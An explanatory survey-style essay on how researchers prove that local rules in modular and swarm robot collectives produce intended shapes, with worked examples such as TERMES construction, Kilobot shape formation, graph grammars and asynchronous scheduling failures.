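# Verifying the Global Behavior of Self-Reconfiguring and Self-Assembling Robot Collectives

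## What these robots are and what it means to verify them

A self-reconfiguring robot consists of many units, usually identical, that can detach, move and reattach to change the robot's overall shape. A self-assembling collective is a group of separate robots that join to form a structure. The Japanese engineer Toshio Fukuda introduced the idea in the late 1980s with a robot called CEBOT. *Modular Self-Reconfigurable Robots*, a survey by Yim, White and colleagues (2008), lists 26 working designs. These machines are attractive because the same units can take many forms and a healthy unit can replace a broken one. Engineers have proposed them for space exploration and for searching collapsed buildings.

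In many of these systems, no central computer directs the robots. Each robot follows *local rules*, instructions that use only its own state and what it senses or hears nearby. Designers care about *global properties*, statements about the whole collective such as "the target shape is complete". Verifying the collective means establishing that the local rules produce the specified global properties.

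### Four kinds of collective

A *module* is one robot unit that can attach to others and form part of a larger structure. In a lattice system, such as ATRON from the University of Southern Denmark, the modules occupy the cells of a regular grid. Each ATRON module is a pair of hemispheres that turn against each other. The structure changes shape when one module grabs another and then rotates by a multiple of 90 degrees to a different position in the grid. Yim and colleagues point out that the grid makes geometry and collision checks comparatively simple, which helps explain why so much of the theory concerns lattices.

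Chain-type robots are strings of modules joined end to end, sometimes with branches or loops. In PolyBot, built at the Palo Alto Research Center, each 50-millimetre module has one rotating joint. PolyBot machines have walked on two legs, moved like a snake, rolled like a tank tread and climbed stairs. The modules can be anywhere in continuous space, so planning a motion or ruling out a collision gets much harder as the chain grows.

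Swarm robots move about freely and need not touch. The best-known example is the Kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating, about a thousand of which assembled into flat shapes in 2014. *A Survey of Autonomous Self-Reconfiguration Methods for Robot-Based Programmable Matter* (Thalamy, Piranda and Bourgeois, 2019) distinguishes modular robots from swarms on the grounds that a modular robot normally has to stay in one piece at all times.

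Construction systems combine active robots with passive building material. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, by Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, describes simple climbing robots that build a requested structure from solid blocks. *CuBot-STT* (2026) describes a more recent robot that walks over a lattice of 120-millimetre cubes, places more cubes and tightens the joints between them.

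The categories overlap a little. The Japanese M-TRAN robot, for example, works as a chain when it performs a task and as a lattice when it rearranges itself.

### From local rules to a shape

A *configuration* is the arrangement of all robots or blocks at one moment, together with their internal states where these matter. They often matter because two structures that look the same can behave differently if their modules' memories differ.

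*Distributed Rhombus Formation of Sliding Squares* (Kostitsyna and Liedtke, 2025) studies the process in a very simple model, where the modules are squares on a grid. In each round, every module checks the eight cells around it, computes a new state from what it finds there, and moves or stays put. A module can move in only two ways. A slide takes it one cell along the flat side of two neighbors, and a *convex transition* takes it around the corner of a single neighbor into the diagonal cell. No module holds a map, and each module's memory stays the same size however large the group gets.

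The modules can still form a rhombus. One module starts in a special state as the leader. The module at the growing end of the shape identifies the next cell to fill and sends a request, which travels from neighbor to neighbor along the boundary. A module that can leave without splitting the structure moves to the empty cell and becomes the new growing end. The process repeats until no modules are left to recruit.

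A module decides whether it can leave safely by checking whether its neighbors would still have a path to one another through the eight cells around it. This check never approves a departure that would disconnect the structure, but it rejects some that would not. For example, if eight modules form a square ring around an empty cell, any one of them could leave and the other seven would stay connected. Yet each module detects only two neighbors with no nearby link between them, so all eight fail the check. Eight cells are sometimes too few to determine whether the whole structure would stay connected. Kostitsyna and Liedtke address this with the request message, whose route around the structure reveals loops that no single module can detect.

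Predicting what a set of rules will produce is the forward problem, and finding rules that produce a wanted result is the backward problem. In the forward problem, the rules already exist and anybody can run them, but each run covers only one starting configuration and one order of events. In the backward problem, someone names a shape and has to find rules that produce it from every permitted start, among an enormous number of candidates that mostly do nothing useful. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, call forward prediction a key open challenge and judge that the backward problem is in general even less well understood. According to an article published by O'Reilly, there is no general way to predict what a set of rules will do, and often the best option is to run an experiment and watch. Verification is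 a forward problem, but it is much easier if the designer chose the rules with a proof in mind.

Researchers often call the results of such rules *emergent*, but they disagree on what the word means. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) describe the core of the usual definition as a property of the whole that arises from interactions among the parts. They follow a common division into three kinds. In nominal emergence, the link from parts to whole is plain, as in a clock. In weak emergence, the link exists but is hard to trace, as in a flock of starlings. In strong emergence, the whole does not reduce to the parts at all, and the standard candidate is consciousness.

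Researchers disagree largely about the observer's role in emergence. Some hold that emergence becomes objective, even measurable, once one fixes how much of the system the observer sees and at what resolution. Vega and Nowzari disagree. They give the example of six objects moving evenly around a circle, which could be parts of one rigid turntable, separate objects drifting in the same current, or robots that steer by a one-bit sensor. The visible paths are identical in all three cases, so whether the observer calls the motion emergent depends on what they know about the system's internal workings.

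In the modest sense, a shape is emergent if it arises from the robots' interactions and no single robot's rule contains it, whether or not anyone predicted it. Other writers tie emergence to surprise, but that definition is nearly useless for verification, because proving in advance that a shape will form would make it no longer emergent.

### Three squares that must form a line

Three square modules that move by slides and convex transitions start in an L, with one module in the middle, one on its north side and one on its east side. They must form a straight line while staying connected. All three follow the same rule: if a module shares a side with exactly one other module and is diagonal to the third, it moves around the corner of its neighbor, away from the third.

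If the north module acts first, it swings around to the west side of the middle module and completes the line. If the east module acts first, it swings to the south side, which also forms a line. No module in a line has a diagonal neighbor, so the rule no longer applies and the modules stop.

If both modules act at once, the north module lands on the west side and the east module lands on the south side, forming another L, turned halfway around. The next round returns them to their starting positions, and they repeat this forever. The *scheduler* is the part of a model that decides which robots act when. It is the only difference between this run, which never succeeds, and the run that succeeds in one move.

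"The modules never disconnect" is a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. The rule satisfies it under both schedulers. At the start, both outer modules touch the middle one along a side. The middle module never moves, because it touches two others and the rule applies only to a module that touches one. An outer module that moves lands on another side of the middle module. So both outer modules still touch the middle one after every permitted step, which keeps all three connected. A statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step is called an *invariant*.

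"The modules eventually form a line" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. The rule here satisfies it if the modules act one at a time but not if they act together. Violations of the two sorts of property require different evidence. A recording can show that a structure broke apart, but a recording alone can't show that a structure will never form, since it might form a minute later. To show that, someone has to find a repeating cycle, as above, or a configuration in which no module can move.

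Getting stuck is easy to arrange. Say a programmer tries to cure the endless turning by having each outer module give way to the other. Both give way, and the L stays an L. That is a *deadlock*, an unfinished configuration from which no rule permits further progress. (The endless turning is a *livelock*: the modules keep moving and get nowhere.)

A better fix is to give the modules a shared sense of left and right, and to let an outer module move only if the other outer module is on its left as it faces the middle one. The north module faces south and has the east module on its left. The east module faces west and has the north module on its right. So only the north module moves, and the line forms under any scheduler that eventually gives it a turn. Kostitsyna and Liedtke also assume a shared sense of left and right, along with a leader, because identical modules in a symmetrical arrangement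 would otherwise have no way to break the tie.

One can check all this by hand because the original rule leads to only four configurations, two bent and two straight. Checking by hand becomes impractical as modules are added. Three squares have six connected arrangements, counting rotated copies separately, but ten have 36,446. Thalamy and colleagues note that the number grows exponentially with the number of modules and becomes too large for ordinary search methods.

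### What people want from a collective

A *specification* is the written list of properties a system must satisfy. For these robots, it usually combines several properties that can hold or fail separately. The three squares, for example, never disconnected or collided, but they turned forever.

An obvious property to verify is that the modules end in the right shape, though defining that shape takes some care. Kostitsyna and Liedtke require the sum of the modules' distances from the leader, measured in grid steps, to be as small as possible. This gives a rhombus whose outermost layer may be only partly full, so many final configurations count as correct. Kostitsyna and Liedtke separately require termination, which means that every module must reach a state in which it has stopped for good. The shape requirement doesn't guarantee this, since a collective can have the right shape and keep moving,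 and termination alone doesn't guarantee the right shape.

Staying connected throughout a reconfiguration is a stricter requirement than being connected whenever the robot is checked. In the model in *Sliding Squares in Parallel* (Akitaya, Fekete and colleagues, 2024), many modules move at once, and a moving module cannot support anything. The structure must therefore stay connected if any or all of the moving modules are removed, both before and after the step. Some robots don't need to stay connected. Thalamy and colleagues describe Roombot, whose modules may separate because they travel over a floor fitted with connectors.

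Models also define collision differently. Akitaya and colleagues forbid two modules to swap places or enter the same cell. They also forbid certain meetings at right angles and moves in which one module would catch up with another. Several other models allow one module to enter a cell while another leaves it at right angles, so a proof that nothing collides in one of those models does not carry over to Akitaya and colleagues' stricter model.

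Proofs also come with conditions on the shapes involved, and a target that meets them is an *admissible shape*. These conditions are easy to get wrong. An earlier paper presented an algorithm for rearranging sliding squares in general, but Akitaya and colleagues report that it is incorrect for some inputs. It works if the shapes contain no two-by-two patch in which only two diagonally opposite cells are full.

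Recovery from faults is the least uniform item, because its meaning depends on which faults occur and how many. In *Smart Cellular Bricks*, a 2026 project by the Japanese company Sakana AI with university and industry partners, bricks exchange messages with their direct neighbors to work out together what sort of object they form. When the experimenters switched off 5% of the bricks, those remaining still identified most objects accurately, and accuracy for the plane and the boat fell little even at 15%. In the guitar, one dead brick in the neck could separate the two halves and ruin the result. A percentage alone would therefore be a poor specification, since the position of the fault matters as much as the number.

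### Verification and validation

Verifying a collective means checking it against its specification, while *validating* it means checking that it serves its purpose in the real world. The three squares can meet their specification and still fail their purpose. Under the original rule, the finished line runs east–west if the north module moves first and north–south if the east module does. Both outcomes satisfy "form a straight line", but if the purpose is to bridge a gap that runs east–west, the north–south line is useless. No proof would reveal this, because the specification doesn't include direction.

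The physical machine can also differ from the model in the proof. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), the move from simulated to real robots introduced changing light, hidden position tags, uneven friction, noisy sensors and late messages. A theorem about perfect squares on a perfect grid does not account for any of these. Physical trials do, but each tends to test a narrow claim. *Self-Reconfiguration Planning for Deformable Quadrilateral Modular Robots* (2026) used seven purpose-built modules to show that hardware could carry out its planner's move sequences, but left control of that hardware outside the study. The trial is decent evidence that the sequences are feasible, but of little else.

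Liang, Ijspeert and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Modular reconfigurable robots*. They find notable progress from the laboratory toward real applications, but a gap remains between what the technology offers and what particular users need.

### How large the collectives are

The largest physical collectives are made of units that cannot move themselves. The French institute FEMTO-ST reports a structure of 1,824 Blinky Blocks, small computing cubes that people plug together by hand. Sakana AI's largest physical object, a round table, had 197 bricks, which also cannot move themselves.

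*Pogobot* (Loi, Macabre and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 200 of its 6-centimetre mobile swarm robots, which cost about 250 euros each, are in daily use at two French institutions. This total does not mean that 200 robots ran in one experiment. The 2026 swarm study with the friction and lighting problems used eight physical robots. Robots that both move and lock together are scarcer still, and the trial with seven quadrilateral modules is a fair recent example.

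Simulated collectives can be much larger. Sakana AI ran assemblies of more than 18,000 cubes, and Thalamy and colleagues had already illustrated a simulated cup of about 38,500 modules turning into a plate. But many simulation studies are small. The 2026 swarm study used 8 to 48 robots, and Bassil, Piranda and colleagues tested 82 to 337 modules in *Distributed Configuration Recognition for 2D Lattice-Based Modular Robots*. Developing collective behavior directly on hardware is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce at scale, according to *Pogosim* (2025), which presents a simulator for the Pogobots. These difficulties explain much of the reliance on simulators. The evidence for collectives of tens of thousands of modules that move themselves comes from simulations or proofs.

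## Proving that local rules build the intended shape

A proof covers every run that the rules permit, often for any number of robots, but it holds only under its assumptions. Hand proofs in this field tend to restrict the targets to shapes the rules can handle, use invariants to show that the structure stays sound at every step, and show that no unfinished configuration is a deadlock. They also need a quantity that every useful step reduces, such as the number of missing blocks, because otherwise the robots might keep moving forever without finishing.

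TERMES, a team of climbing robots that builds with solid blocks, is a good example because nearly every condition in its proof comes from something the robots physically cannot do.

### A route the robots can climb

A TERMES robot carries one block at a time. It can climb or descend one block height, and it can attach a block to a neighboring site only at the level where it stands. It can't force a block into a gap between two others, and it may have trouble carrying one down a narrow corridor. In the basic system, robots never remove blocks, so mistakes are permanent.

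In the 2011 version, Werfel and colleagues make all the robots walk the same single-file path. Seen from above, the target is a map of sites, each marked with the height of its finished stack. The target is admissible if someone can draw a path over the map that meets five conditions:

1. The path starts and ends on the perimeter of the structure.
2. It passes through every site exactly once.
3. The finished height changes by at most one block from each site to the next.
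4. No site has, on two opposite sides, sites that the path has already passed through.
5. No site lies directly between two sites whose finished stacks are more than two blocks higher than its own.

The third condition keeps the path climbable. The fourth means no robot has to squeeze a block between two others, and the fifth rules out deep, narrow corridors.

Before construction begins, a program called the compiler runs a depth-first search for such a path. It tries each perimeter site of height 1 as a starting point and extends the path one site at a time. Whenever it can't continue without breaking a condition, it backs up and tries another direction. The search either finds a valid path or shows that none exists. If it finds one, every robot receives the path and the finished heights. The robots sense only their surroundings, but the path they follow was computed from the whole structure.

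### Why the order of the blocks matters

A robot with a block walks along the path and checks each site it stands on. It may add a block there if the plan calls for one, the next site is level with this one, and the previous site is either higher, or level and already finished. To add the block, it steps forward to the next site and attaches the block to the site it has just left.

In one example, three sites in a row, A, B and C, have target heights of 1, 2 and 1. The path from A to C meets all five conditions. Site A holds the marker block that shows the robots where to begin, so the current heights are 1, 0 and 0.

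The first robot steps down from A to the ground at B. The plan calls for a block there, C is level with B, and A is higher, so the robot moves on to C and places its block at B. The heights are now 1, 1, 0. The second robot reaches B, which still needs a block, but the rule forbids placing one because C is lower. The robot continues to C, where the rule allows a block, and the heights become 1, 1, 1. When the third robot reaches B, C is level with B, and A is level and finished, so the robot places a second block at B and completes the structure. The rule permits only this order of placement: A, B, C, B.

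Suppose that a robot standing on A ignored the rule and put the second block on B before C had its first. The heights of A, B and C would be 1, 2 and 0. Later robots could climb from A to B but would then face a two-block drop. No robot that keeps to the path could reach C or place a block there, and no robot can remove the extra block. The structure would be deadlocked even though every block is in a planned position.

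### The proof for branching routes

Some targets need routes that split and rejoin. The 2011 version allowed such routes, but depending on the order in which robots arrived, two parallel branches could grow first, and a robot would later have to force blocks into the row between them. Werfel and colleagues designed their branching routes by hand and left for future work a compiler that could prevent this problem.

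Werfel and colleagues supplied the compiler in 2014. It draws an arrow between every two neighboring sites to show which way robots may travel. To prevent gaps, each unbroken row of blocks has to grow outward from a single first block, so after drawing an arrow, the compiler continues drawing arrows in a straight line to the end of the row. It backtracks if the arrows form a loop, or if some site has no climbable way in or no climbable way out. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of sites, although they report that typical structures appear to take much less time.

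A site's *parents* are the neighbors with arrows into it, and its *children* are the neighbors its own arrows lead to. Write h for a site's current height and H for its finished height. A robot carrying a block may add it at site s if three things are true:

- The site needs another block: h(s) < H(s).
- Every parent p is higher or finished: h(p) > h(s) or h(p) = H(p).
- Every child c is level with s, unless the finished step between them is too big to climb anyway: h(c) = h(s) or |H(c) − H(s)| > 1.

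The proof has four parts.

*The robots never build a cliff across their own route.* A step between two neighboring sites is climbable if their finished heights differ by at most one. The invariant is that the current heights across a climbable step also differ by at most one. This is true at the start, when the marker has height 1 and everything else has height 0. It stays true when a robot adds a block at a site s. A child across a climbable step was level with s before the addition, so s is now one higher than the child. A parent that was higher than s was exactly one higher, so the two are now level. If a parent was already finished, s can't rise more than one above it, because their finished heights differ by at most one.

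*No needed block becomes physically impossible to place.* A robot places a block at site s while standing on a child of s, and the two sites have to be level. The child can't be higher than s while s is unfinished, because a child gains a block only when its parent is higher or finished. If the child is lower, it also needs a block and has to get it first. The same may be true of the child's own child, and so on, but a finite structure has only finitely many such sites.

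*The rule never forbids every needed block at once.* Suppose it did. Then each unfinished site would be waiting for an unfinished parent or child. A site that waits for a child is higher than the child, and a site that waits for a parent is level with the parent. Two sites therefore can't wait for each other, since they would have to be level and not level. A longer circle of waiting sites is impossible too. Heights along it never rise, so to get back to the start they would all have to be equal. Every site in the circle would then be waiting for a parent, which would require a loop of arrows, and the compiler has excluded those. With no circles, the chain of waiting has to end at a site where the rule permits a block, which contradicts the assumption. (The published proof mentions only the absence of loops. The heights are needed as well, because a chain that alternates between parents and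 children could go around in a circle without following a loop of arrows.)

*Two robots never place conflicting blocks.* The check involves only a site and its immediate neighbors, and robots keep more than one empty site between them. Where two branches merge, one robot waits for the other. Two blocks placed at the same time therefore have the same effect as two placed one after the other.

The robots eventually finish the structure because each new block reduces the number still missing by one, and nothing increases that number. This requires that a robot carrying a block eventually reach an open site. On a single path, every robot passes every site. On a branching route, the robots must choose their turns so that they keep visiting every branch, which random choice achieves with probability 1. Traffic jams could also stop progress, so a robot that waits too long next to the structure leaves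 and returns after a random interval.

The proof assumes that robots place every block where they intend to and never lose track of their position. *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* (Petersen, 2014) describes the engineering meant to make these assumptions nearly true of the three physical robots, including control software that detects small errors and recovers from them.

### The Kilobot algorithm

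Kilobots have no grid to count along, and they can sense only a neighbor's approximate distance, not its direction. They estimate that distance from the strength of the neighbor's infrared signal. The robots start packed together in a group, all carrying the same program and a picture of the target shape. A person places four specially programmed seed robots beside the group to mark where the shape should begin.

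The algorithm combines three simple behaviors. In *edge-following*, a robot moves along the rim of the group, steering by its distance from the stationary robots there. In *gradient formation*, each robot gets a number that approximates how many robots away it is from a seed. The seed sends out a message containing a number, and each robot increases the number before passing the message on. In *localization*, a robot computes its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already have coordinates and don't all lie on one line.

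A robot compares its gradient number with its neighbors' to work out whether it is on the outer rim. Robots on the rim set off at random times, to avoid congestion, and follow the edge around to the seeds, so the original group dissolves from the outside in. A robot that enters the target area keeps following the edge until it is about to leave the area again or comes next to a stationary robot with the same gradient number, and then it stops for good. Because of the second condition, robots with equal numbers collect in bands, and the shape grows in layers.

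The designers proved that this procedure forms the target correctly. The proof is harder than the one for TERMES because there is no grid. The robots pack together differently in every run, so the proof can't rely on a fixed list of positions. The target is therefore a boundary to fill, with no assigned places inside it.

The proof requires a target shape without holes, and it limits the shape further so that robots can move around its edge. It also relies on an idealized model of how robots move, measure distance and exchange messages. The idealization matters a lot for edge-following, because one stalled robot can block the robots behind it. To get a thousand physical robots to finish a shape, the designers had to add procedures that let neighboring robots detect such faults.

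### One proof for many lattice robots

The TERMES proof covers one kind of machine. In *Generic Decentralized Control for a Class of Self-Reconfigurable Robots*, Butler, Kotay and colleagues (2002) tried to prove rules correct once and reuse the proofs for different robots. They wrote the rules for an abstract module on a grid that can move over the surface of its neighbors. A fuller version followed in 2004. According to innovations report's *Proving That Shape-Shifting Robots Can Get A Move On*, each set of rules has about a dozen, for tasks such as crossing rough terrain, climbing obstacles and entering small tunnels. The proofs guarantee that the robot neither falls apart nor gets irreversibly stuck. The researchers analyzed only the simpler sets by hand.

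Kotay and Rus, in *Generic Distributed Assembly and Repair Algorithms for Self-Reconfiguring Robots*, explain how the reuse works. Their abstract module is a cube that, like the three squares, can slide and make convex transitions. It can also switch surfaces at an inside corner. No three-dimensional robot they knew of performed all three moves exactly, but a real module, or a small group of modules acting as one, can often imitate each move with a series of its own. If every abstract move has such a counterpart, every run of the real robot corresponds to a run of the model, and anything true of all the model's runs is also true of the robot.

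The model's weak point is that it treats every move as instantaneous. A real module passes through intermediate positions that the model leaves out, so someone has to check those positions separately for collisions and broken connections. *Lattice automata for control of self-reconfigurable robots* lists other mismatches between grid rules and hardware, including limits on how modules can move and the unrealistic assumption that all modules share a sense of direction. It finds that such rules have worked for simple control problems but must be combined with other distributed algorithms for harder ones.

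These rules suit locomotion because the exact shape hardly matters, but building a particular shape is harder. Kotay and Rus give 19 rules that turn a flat sheet of modules into a cube. Each module stores the cube's position and dimensions and tracks its own location. Modules may climb only along the outside of the cube, and once inside they may move only sideways or diagonally downward, so the cube fills from the bottom up. As in TERMES, much of what the rules do is enforce a building order.

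For these rules Kotay and Rus don't give an argument that covers every size. A computer generated all the reachable configurations for small sheets, up to 20 modules in a single layer, and found no endless cycles and no wrong endings. For larger sheets they used random simulations and a statistical bound. If a fraction ε of the possible orders of events led to failure, the chance of n random runs all succeeding would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. To push that chance below δ, it is enough to have

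n > (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

With ε and δ both set to 0.0001, this comes to about 92,104 successful runs. All 100,000 runs for sheets of up to 64 modules succeeded.

That is decent evidence but much weaker than a proof. Even nine modules can form their square in 409,925,334 different orders, and 0.01% of that is about 41,000. The bound also assumes that orders occur as often as they do in the simulator, but physical robots may produce some orders far more often.

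### Assembly as rewriting a graph

In *Graph Grammars for Self Assembling Robotic Systems*, Klavins, Ghrist and Lipsky represent each robot as a labeled point and each attachment as a line between two points, leaving out geometry. A rule replaces one small pattern of labels and lines with another, and a set of such rules is a *graph grammar*.

In one of their examples, every robot starts with the label a. Two a robots that meet join, and both become b. When an a robot meets a b robot, they join, the a robot becomes b and the b robot becomes c. Two b robots that meet also join, and both become c. The label b therefore marks the end of a chain, and c marks a robot with two neighbors. Chains can keep growing until their ends meet. Since no rule applies to c robots, a closed ring is *stable*, which means no rule can change it.

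These rules produce rings of every size. Klavins and colleagues prove that if each rule involves only two robots, no set of rules can produce rings of four and no other size. Cutting the same bond in two rings of four and joining the loose ends of one to those of the other makes a ring of eight. Every robot in the large ring has the same label as its counterpart in a small one, and its neighbors have the same labels too. Any series of two-robot rules that builds the ring of four can therefore also build the ring of eight. If no such rule can change the small ring, none can change the large one.

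This result does not apply to rules for three robots, because they can close a triangle. Klavins and colleagues give a procedure that writes rules for any connected target. The rules first assemble the robots into a branching shape without loops, then add temporary bonds that divide the missing loops into triangles, and finally remove the surplus bonds. No rule involves more than three robots, and the target is the only stable outcome.

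The theorem assumes an endless supply of identical robots, so a limited number of robots may not reach the target shape even if it is the only stable result. Suppose the target is a chain of three, and the rules first join two robots into a pair and then add a single robot to the pair. Four robots are enough for one chain, but they may form two pairs, leaving no single robot to join either. To resolve this kind of deadlock, Klavins and colleagues suggest letting unfinished groups break up at random with a low probability.

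Their model also allows attachments that real robots couldn't make, for example because other robots are in the way. *3D Reconfiguration Using Graph Grammars for Modular Robotics* (Pickem, 2010) takes these geometric constraints into account. A central planner works out a path for every cube and translates the paths into rules, which the cubes then apply using only information about their neighbors. Pickem proves that the target is the only possible outcome, provided that neither the starting shape nor the target encloses an empty space and that the two overlap in at least one module. Because the planner chooses every path in advance, the rules leave the cubes much less freedom than TERMES robots have.

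### Why random moves did not always finish the job

Early designers of modular robots used local rules as far as they could and relied on random moves for the rest. In *Concurrent metamorphosis of hexagonal robot chains into simple connected configurations*, Walter, Welch and Amato describe one such method, by Satoshi Murata and colleagues. Each module compares its connections with the kinds of connection in the target shape and calculates how suitable it is to move. The modules that score above their local average then move in random directions. Walter and colleagues judge the process slow and apparently impractical for large configurations.

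Self-reconfiguring robots that follow local rules often reached the target shape but sometimes didn't. Stoy (2006), in *Using cellular automata and gradients to control self-reconfiguration*, calls this the problem of convergence. A module can end up in a pocket where every move takes it further from the place that needs filling. Hollow or solid regions can also trap spare modules. Random moves may free a trapped module but aren't guaranteed to.

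One remedy is to require the structure to perform a function instead of matching an exact shape, so that a few stuck modules don't matter. For their hole-repair rules, Kotay and Rus count a repair as successful if at least one complete layer of modules covers the hole. In the test that left the most gaps, 3,300 of 7,000 simulated repairs had a vacancy below the top layer, but all 7,000 sealed the hole. Another remedy is to require the exact shape and enforce an order of construction, as TERMES does.

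Stoy changes the target shape by using a program to convert a three-dimensional drawing into a porous version, with regular gaps that spare modules can move through. One module becomes the seed and sends out a signal whose value rises with distance, and spare modules follow it to the empty positions. A module that reaches its place becomes a new seed if any of its neighbors are still missing.

Stoy proves that the robot stays connected while this happens. Modules that have reached their final places send out a second signal, which gives every other module its distance from the nearest of them. A module may leave only if its departure wouldn't change any neighbor's distance, which means that every neighbor has another connection to the finished part that is just as short.

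Stoy argues that the robot always completes the shape because porous targets contain no traps. Every simulated run succeeded, with twenty repetitions for each task. But the simulator moved only one module at a time, and Stoy notes that a real robot would also have to keep two modules from entering the same cell.

A proof is still possible when robots act randomly. In a later method for swarms, the designer lists local situations chosen so that every robot can be in one of them only when the pattern is complete. A robot in any other situation keeps moving. The designer then proves, from the local situations alone, that the swarm can always reach the pattern from its current arrangement. This means the swarm will eventually form the pattern, but the proof doesn't limit how long that takes.

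### What the restriction to admissible shapes costs

Admissibility depends on the algorithm as much as on the shape. For example, the 2011 TERMES compiler rejects a flat T made of one central block and three blocks around it, because no path can pass through all four sites exactly once. The 2014 compiler accepts the T because a route can enter along one arm and split at the middle. The 2011 rejection was correct, but it applied only to that compiler's method.

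Hardware limits exclude other shapes. TERMES robots can't build a roof or an overhang, because every block needs a stack beneath it. They also can't directly build a lone tower three blocks high, because they can't climb its sides. Werfel and colleagues get around this with two temporary staircases, one for going up and one for coming down, which the robots remove from the top down once the tower is complete. Their 2011 theorem covers only the construction routine, so removing the stairs would need a separate proof.

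Designers may also exclude shapes for speed. Walter and colleagues study hexagonal modules that move in lockstep from a straight chain into a target shape, without exchanging messages. The modules travel across the target along a path, much as TERMES robots do. Moving modules separated by only one empty cell deadlock in sharp corners, so Walter and colleagues keep two empty cells between them. Targets must still leave room for this traffic. For example, where the path runs north and later turns south, at least three columns must separate the two stretches. Moving fewer modules at once would permit more shapes but take longer.

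For the Kilobots, the exclusion of holes rules out even a simple shape such as a ring. *A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling* (2025) presents an algorithm that can form shapes with holes, along with a proof that it is correct. The algorithm divides the target shape into ribbons of cells on a hexagonal grid and uses them to determine the order in which the robots move. This allows a wider range of shapes, but the robots are less independent because the planning is centralized.

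Some methods are not limited to a restricted class of shapes. Abel, Akitaya and colleagues credit the robotics researchers Fitch, Butler and Rus with a simple strategy for sliding cubes that is universal, meaning it can turn any connected configuration into any other. *Generic distributed universal constant-force reconfiguration of 2D lattice-based modular robotic systems* gives local rules that do this on flat grids. The modules first form a strip and then build the target from it. For hexagonal modules, the first stage takes 166 rules and the second takes 70. Forming the strip first can require a lot of movement even when the start and the target are nearly the same.

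Designers can also prove less about the final shape. Werfel and colleagues give rules by which TERMES robots lay out paths that branch at random, so nobody can predict the exact result. They argue that construction still never deadlocks, because a robot checks the surrounding area before extending a path and always leaves an aisle at least two blocks wide. Avoiding deadlock is enough if the user needs a network of paths but doesn't care exactly where they run.

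Limiting a method to a restricted class of structures is least troublesome when users can test whether a target belongs to that class before construction starts. The TERMES compiler runs this test, so a user learns that a target is impossible before the robots place any blocks. Without it, the user might discover the problem only when the robots cannot finish a half-built structure.

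## Proofs that fail when robots act at the same time

Kotay and Rus's abstract modules move instantly, and Stoy's simulator moved only one module at a time. Simplifications like these shorten proofs because every robot acts on accurate information about its surroundings. Physical robots take time to sense, calculate and move, and their neighbors keep acting in the meantime, so a move that was sensible when it began can be harmful by the time it ends. One published algorithm let two robots collide this way, and the difficulty of covering every such case by hand has probably contributed to errors in other algorithms.

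### The look-compute-move cycle

Much of the theory describes a robot's behavior as a repeating cycle. The robot takes a snapshot of where the other robots are (*look*), runs its algorithm on the snapshot to get a destination (*compute*), and travels there (*move*). The destination may be the spot it already occupies, and the robot may sit idle before the next cycle.

*A methodology to design distributed algorithms for mobile entities* (Cicerone, Di Stefano and Navarra, 2020) uses a version of this model that assumes very little about the robots. They are identical points in the plane, with no memory of earlier cycles, no way to send messages and no shared sense of direction. A robot may stop short of its destination, as long as it covers some minimum distance each time.

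The scheduler determines how the cycles of different robots overlap:

- **Fully synchronous (FSYNC):** all robots take part in every round. They look at the same moment, then all compute, then all move.
- **Semi-synchronous (SSYNC):** some robots may sit out a round, but those that take part stay in step.
- **Asynchronous (ASYNC):** each robot runs its cycles at its own pace, and any phase may last any finite time.

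In an asynchronous run, a robot may look while another is halfway through a move or about to start one. The snapshot shows only positions, so the observing robot can't detect either case.

A proof has to cover the worst possible timing, so researchers model the scheduler as an adversary. They usually require it to be fair, which means that every robot keeps getting turns. An algorithm that works under the asynchronous scheduler also works under the other two, because asynchronous schedules include those that keep the robots in step. For the same reason, if no algorithm can do a task when all the robots move in step, none can do it asynchronously. But a proof that an algorithm works in the synchronous model does not show that it works in the asynchronous one.

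### Two robots on a track

Two robots face each other on a straight track, A at the 0-meter mark and B at the 10-meter mark. They should get close without colliding, and both follow the same rule: measure the distance to the other robot and travel 40% of it.

If both robots act together, each travels 4 meters, and the distance between them shrinks from 10 meters to 2. If only one acts, the distance shrinks to 6 meters. Each synchronous or semi-synchronous round therefore multiplies the distance by 0.2 or 0.6. The distance approaches zero but never reaches it, so "A is to the left of B" is an invariant.

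An asynchronous run can go like this:

1. A looks, measures 10 meters and computes a destination at the 4-meter mark. It is slow to start moving.
2. B looks, measures 10 meters and drives to the 6-meter mark.
3. B looks again, measures 6 meters and drives another 2.4 meters, to the 3.6-meter mark.
4. A finally sets off for the 4-meter mark and hits B.

Both robots followed the rule. The proof fails because it assumes that a robot travels 40% of the current distance, but A travels 40% of an outdated distance. In an asynchronous proof, the configuration has to include every move that a robot has computed but not finished, and the invariant has to allow for those moves. B cannot sense A's unfinished move, so the designer has to choose a rule that is safe whatever that move is.

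For example, someone could paint a line halfway between the robots and have each one travel 40% of its distance to the line. A's destination is then safe however long A waits, because B never crosses the line. Letting only one robot move also works, but the robots then need a way to break the tie, as with the three squares.

In a symmetric configuration, the same rule gives a move to two robots at once. One may complete its move while the other's is still pending. A third robot then sees what looks like an ordinary asymmetric configuration and cannot tell that another move is coming. Cicerone and colleagues say that such *pending moves* make it much harder to design algorithms for symmetric configurations.

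### Modules that expand and contract

Programmable matter is a proposed material made of many tiny modules that could change its shape on command. Researchers have studied it since 2014 with the *amoebot model*, in which the modules usually occupy positions on a triangular grid. A module fills one position when contracted and two neighboring positions when expanded. To move, it expands into an empty position and then contracts out of its old one.

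Two neighbors can also perform a *handover*. A contracted module can push into one of the two positions of an expanded neighbor, which makes the neighbor contract, or an expanded module can contract and pull a contracted neighbor into the position it leaves. The position stays occupied in both cases, so a chain of modules can travel without breaking.

*The Canonical Amoebot Model* (Daymude, Richa and Scheideler, 2021) explains that the original amoebot model implicitly assumed that simultaneous actions don't interfere. Most authors therefore analyzed their algorithms as if at most one module were active at a time. Such an analysis misses several kinds of failure. Two modules may try to expand into the same empty position. A module may ask a neighbor for information and lose contact before the answer arrives. A module may check that a rule applies, then act on it after the situation has changed.

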